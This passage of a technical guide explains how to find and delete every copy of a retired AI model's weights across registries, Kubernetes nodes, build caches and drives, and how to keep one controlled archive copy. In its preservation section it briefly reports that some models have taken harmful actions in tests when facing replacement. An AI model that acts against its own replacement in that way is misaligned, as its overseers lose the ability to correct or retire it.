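| Total | 206 | About 3.0 TB | 406 | About 5.2 TB |

Deleting the image from all three registries removes three of the 206 copies. The nodes hold more than 97% of the data, but the other six copies matter just as much, because nodes can download the weights again from a registry or mirror, and a build machine can upload them again.

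The count leaves out the original file in the build directory, disk snapshots, backups and anything a customer has copied, so a real company would probably find more than 206 copies.

### A workable order

If the company wants to keep an archive copy, it should make and test that copy before deleting anything. The rest can follow this order:

1. Record the digest of the weights layer, its DiffID (the digest of the uncompressed archive) and a hash of every weights file. Every later search depends on these values, and they are hard to reconstruct once the manifest is gone.
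2. Find every manifest that lists the layer, in every repository, including untagged images and exported build caches. A single remaining manifest protects the layer from garbage collection. If a current release still contains the old weights in a lower layer, rebuild that release first.
3. Stop new deployments and pulls. Turn off the autoscaler, preloading jobs, replication rules and any build that produces the image. Withdraw pull permission from nodes, mirrors and staff, but keep one administrator account for the removal.
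4. Drain the running pods once users have moved to another model, and delete finished jobs that used it, because a leftover container stops the kubelet from removing the image.
5. Delete disk templates and snapshots that contain the model, then clear the nodes or replace them. If the templates stay, new nodes will arrive with the weights already on disk.
6. Delete the image from each replica and mirror and from the source registry, since a deletion in one often doesn't reach the others.
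7. Purge the build caches on build machines, in registries and in CI services. A cache exported to a registry has its own manifest, so it would keep the layer alive through the next step.
8. Run garbage collection on each registry. It comes last because the collector removes only layers that no manifest lists. With a hosted registry, the team has to wait for the provider to do it.

For step 1, an open-source registry client called crane can print the size and digest of each layer:

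```
crane manifest registry.example/models/chat:v1 |
  jq -r '.layers[] | "\(.size) \(.digest)"'
```

In this example, the entry of about 11.3 billion bytes is the weights layer. The image's configuration file lists the DiffIDs in the same order.

Withdrawing pull permission in step 3 doesn't stop a node from starting an image it already has, so the team also needs an admission rule that rejects new pods naming the image. Kyverno and the Sigstore policy-controller inspect the images named in pod definitions, but Kliukovkin notes that both currently need custom configuration to check image volumes. A rule written only for ordinary containers could let a pod mount the retired model as a volume. If KServe's init container fetches the model, the model's address appears only as an argument to that container, and image checks don't inspect arguments.

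### How the wrong order brings the layer back

If the team reduces the service to zero pods and clears all 200 nodes but leaves the autoscaler on, the next request for the model will start a pod, and its node will pull the image again. If that happens on ten nodes, ten copies return, or 20 if the nodes keep both forms. The team may still believe the nodes are clean because they were clean when it checked.

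If the team forgets a mirror, clients may still get the model from it. If the team empties the mirror while the source still has the image and accepts the mirror's login, the next request through the mirror fetches the layer again. A scheduled Harbor replication rule can also refill a replica that somebody has just emptied. Stopping pulls and replication in step 3 prevents all of this, so the order of deletions in step 6 matters less.

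Build jobs can restore the layer even after garbage collection. If a nightly build runs on a machine that still has the weights in its cache, and nothing has changed, the builder reuses the saved layer. The registry no longer has that layer, so the client uploads it, and the same digest is back under a new tag. If the build originally downloaded the model in a RUN step, this works even when the download source no longer exists, because the builder skips the download. If the build file still includes the model and the source file is still available, purging the cache is not enough, and the team has to change or delete the build job as well.

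### Checking registries and nodes

A search for the tag proves very little, since the tag is the first thing to disappear. The team should ask each registry for the layer by digest, in every repository found in step 2:

```
curl -I -H "Authorization: Bearer $TOKEN" \
  https://registry.example/v2/models/chat/blobs/sha256:4be1...
```

This requests only the headers, so it doesn't download 11 GB. A 404 response means the repository no longer serves the layer, while a 200 response or a redirect to a storage address means it still does. A 401 or 403 response means only that the registry refused the login. Because the team withdrew most logins in step 3, the check has to use the administrator account that still has access. The team should also try a full pull using the manifest's digest.

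The team should test a mirror only after the source has stopped serving the layer, because an earlier test request may cause the mirror to fetch it.

A layer's data may still be on disk after the registry returns a 404 for it. If the company runs its own registry, an administrator can look for the digest in the storage directory. With a hosted registry, the customer normally has to rely on the provider to confirm deletion. Backups of the registry's storage may keep the layer longer, so the team should note when the last backup containing it expires.

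Nodes need a direct inspection. NIST's container guide warns that looking at a host's directories usually shows only the outer boundary of a layered file system, and advises investigators to find out which storage system is in use. With containerd's default storage, an administrator can find both forms of the model with one command:

```
find /var/lib/containerd -type f -size +1G -exec sha256sum {} +
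```

The command prints a hash for every file larger than about 1 GB. A compressed layer's hash matches the layer digest, and an unpacked weights file's hash matches the file hash from step 1. If a node has 800 GB of large files and a disk that reads 125 MiB per second, like the one in Kliukovkin's first study, the command takes about 1.7 hours. All 200 nodes can run it at the same time.

This search doesn't work on lazy-pulling caches, which store a model in pieces. The eStargz snapshotter, for example, keeps fetched data in two directories, `httpcache` and `fscache`. An administrator has to confirm that the retired image's data is gone from both, or empty them after moving other pods off the node.

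Machines that were switched off during the cleanup are easy to miss. A stopped virtual machine keeps its disk, so it rejoins the cluster with the old image store when someone restarts it. The team should compare its results with a list of all machines and disks, not only the nodes that Kubernetes currently reports.

A company can also rehearse the removal with a public model, using the network check that revealed Kliukovkin's leftover caches. It packages the model the same way as its own, pulls the image to one node, removes it, and pulls it again while counting the bytes received. With the gzip version of Mistral-7B, a clean node has to receive about 11.3 GB on the second pull. If it receives much less, the removal procedure left part of the layer behind.

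### The same weights under another digest

Searching for a layer's digest finds only exact copies of that layer. Kliukovkin packed the same Mistral-7B model in four ways: as one gzip layer, eight gzip layers, eight zstd layers, and in the eStargz format. A search for the digest of the single gzip layer would miss the other three images. A search for one very large layer would miss them too, since the eight gzip layers average only about 1.4 GB each.

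How much a search can find depends on what somebody did to the weights:

| Change | Layer digest | DiffID | Hash of the weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the same archive again with another method | Changes | Same | Same |
| Pack the file again with a new timestamp | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Convert the image to eStargz | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Divide the model's files among several layers | Changes | Changes | Same |
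| Convert the weights to another format or to four bits | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Packaging has no effect on the file hash, which covers only the file's contents.

Searching for DiffIDs is quick because they are in configuration files of a few kilobytes. Searching a registry for file hashes is slow because it requires downloading and unpacking each candidate layer. Limiting the search to layers over 1 GB avoids most of this work when looking for full models, but would miss a 100 MB adapter. It makes sense to search for the digest and DiffID everywhere first, then check file hashes in the repositories and machines used by people who worked on the model.

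Some teams will already have the file hashes from a model's signature. Kliukovkin describes OpenSSF Model Signing, a format published in 2025 by an open-source security group, in which the signature covers a list of hashes for the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. The signatures are meant to let a server confirm it has the right model, but teams can also use the list to find old copies.

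Searching by hash won't find the versions in the table's last row, because any change to a weights file changes its hash, even an edit to the descriptive text at the start. A four-bit copy has different bytes throughout but may still perform nearly as well as the original. To find these versions, the team has to trace which jobs and people read the original file, then look through their storage for large files of any name. That search depends on good records and will probably miss some copies in a company where researchers copy models freely.

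### Encrypted layers and destroying the key

If the company encrypted the layers before distributing them, it can disable many copies by destroying a key. The open-source library OCIcrypt encrypts each layer of a container image with a random key, encrypts that key for each intended recipient, and stores the encrypted keys in the manifest. A node with the right private key can recover the layer's key and unpack the image. If nobody has any of the private keys any more, all the encrypted copies become unreadable, including those the company doesn't know about.

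Destroying the key disables only the copies that are still encrypted. Containerd stores the encrypted layer as it arrived and decrypts it during unpacking, so the unpacked files on the node are readable. In the example with 406 copies, destroying the key disables 204: three in registries, one in the mirror and 200 compressed layers on nodes. The other 202, in the nodes' unpacked files and the two build caches, contain about 2.9 TB of readable weights. If the nodes keep only unpacked files, destroying the key disables only four of the 206 copies.

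The method is still useful for the copies that are hardest to find, such as an abandoned storage bucket, an old registry backup or a mirror run by another team. It does nothing about a customer who still has both the image and a key.

NIST calls this method cryptographic erase. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) recommends it only when an organisation encrypted all the target data before storing it, and requires the organisation to eliminate every copy of the keys, including backups. Encrypting a model now and then discarding the key doesn't remove earlier readable copies. The final version appeared in September 2025, and its changes include more guidance on eliminating keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device (NIST, 2025). BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, adds in its summary,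 *NIST 800-88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, that organisations must also eliminate keys used to protect or derive other keys, and keep detailed records.

Those conditions can be hard to meet on a Kubernetes cluster. In containerd's documentation for nerdctl, a command-line tool, private keys go under `/etc/containerd/ocicrypt/keys`. If all 200 nodes use the same key, there are 200 copies of it, plus any in disk templates and backups. A central key service would leave fewer copies to delete. Each model also needs its own key, because deleting a shared key would disable the other models too.

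Current versions of containerd can decrypt such images for Kubernetes. *Configure Image Decryption*, in the containerd 2.1 documentation, describes a setup in which each node holds a key. The feature depends on imgcrypt, which containerd's *imgcrypt image encryption library and command line tool* describes as a "non-core subproject". The imgcrypt code uses containerd 2 and received updates in May 2025. An operator has to configure the keys and the decryption program on the nodes, and should test the exact containerd version before relying on the feature.

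Encryption also makes copies harder to recognise. OCIcrypt chooses a new random key each time, so encrypting the same layer twice gives two different digests, and a file-hash search can't match the files inside either one. The DiffID still identifies the layer, because it is stored in the image configuration, which nerdctl leaves unencrypted. The configuration also contains the start command and environment variables, so a password in an environment variable remains readable.

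### What ordinary deletion leaves on a drive

When containerd deletes a file, the drive may keep the old data until something overwrites it. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft describes three stronger methods. Clearing protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface, usually by overwriting the data. Purging is meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory, and it may leave the drive usable. Destruction is also meant to prevent laboratory recovery, but it makes the drive unusable. Overwriting is unreliable on flash drives, which can move data to spare cells that the computer can't address. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, because the extra passes add very little protection.

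A retired model is difficult to erase because the node's drive also contains data that is still in use. The draft recommends sanitising the whole drive, since data may have spread beyond the part chosen for erasure. But it allows partial erasure in some circumstances, for example when a data centre keeps the drive, customers can reach it only through ordinary commands, and the organisation trusts the erasure method. For most companies, a sensible approach is to delete the model from nodes that stay in service, then purge or destroy each drive when it leaves the company's control.

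Cloud customers can't reach the physical drive, and the draft says cryptographic erase may be the only workable option. Before uploading a private model, they therefore need to know who controls the disk's encryption key and whether deleting the disk also destroys that key. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, lists IEEE 2883.2, a standard for erasing data from cloud and virtual storage, as still under development.

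### Reasons to keep one copy

A company should sometimes keep a copy of a retired model. If the new model fails, the company may need the old one back within minutes. An auditor may ask it to reproduce a decision the model made last year, or a court case may require it to preserve the model as evidence (a legal hold). In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise system owners to consult privacy and records officers before erasing anything, and note that US federal agencies may destroy official records only under procedures set by law. Lawyers should decide before step 4, when the first data is deleted, whether one verified copy satisfies a hold or whether logs and configuration must be kept too.

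Rollback is a weak reason to leave the model on 200 nodes. In Kliukovkin's second study, a node with a fast disk and a nearby registry took a median of about 111 seconds to start serving Mistral-7B when it had no copy on its disk, compared with about 11 seconds for models already on the node. Keeping the weights on the nodes would save roughly 100 seconds. If all 200 nodes pulled at once, they would download about 2.3 TB and might take longer. Even so, a company that can accept a few minutes' delay can keep the rollback copy in one registry and clear the nodes immediately.

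Some laboratories want to keep retired weights for much longer. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model the company uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company gives four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, some models have taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have morally relevant preferences, which it calls the most speculative reason. It says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number, but describes preserving the weights as low-cost.

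Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again one day, according to its *Model deprecations*, and it could not do so if it deleted the weights.

The commitment doesn't require copies on old serving machines. A forgotten cache is a poor archive because the kubelet may delete it when the disk fills up, and nobody checks whether the files are still intact. It is also insecure, since nobody monitors who reads it. A controlled archive has a named owner, a short list of people who can open it, a log of every access and a date for reviewing whether to keep it. RAND similarly advises holding weights in a few centrally managed places. In the worked example, one archive copy would take up 14.5 GB instead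 of 3.0 or 5.2 TB. A second copy elsewhere would be needed if losing the model would be serious.

The archive should also contain what is needed to run the model. In the discussion of *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation*, one participant suggests that restarting an old model now and then would use little computing power, but that installing all its dependencies could be costly. A complete serving image is a better archive format than the weights file alone because it already includes most of that software, although it may still need compatible GPUs and drivers. Starting the archived image occasionally shows whether it still works.

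If the archive is a repository on the same Distribution registry as the old image, its manifest prevents garbage collection from deleting the old layer. A separate registry or storage account avoids this. If the archive uses the same encryption key as the retired image, destroying the key makes the archive unreadable too, so the company should encrypt the archive with a new key and test a restore before it destroys the old key.
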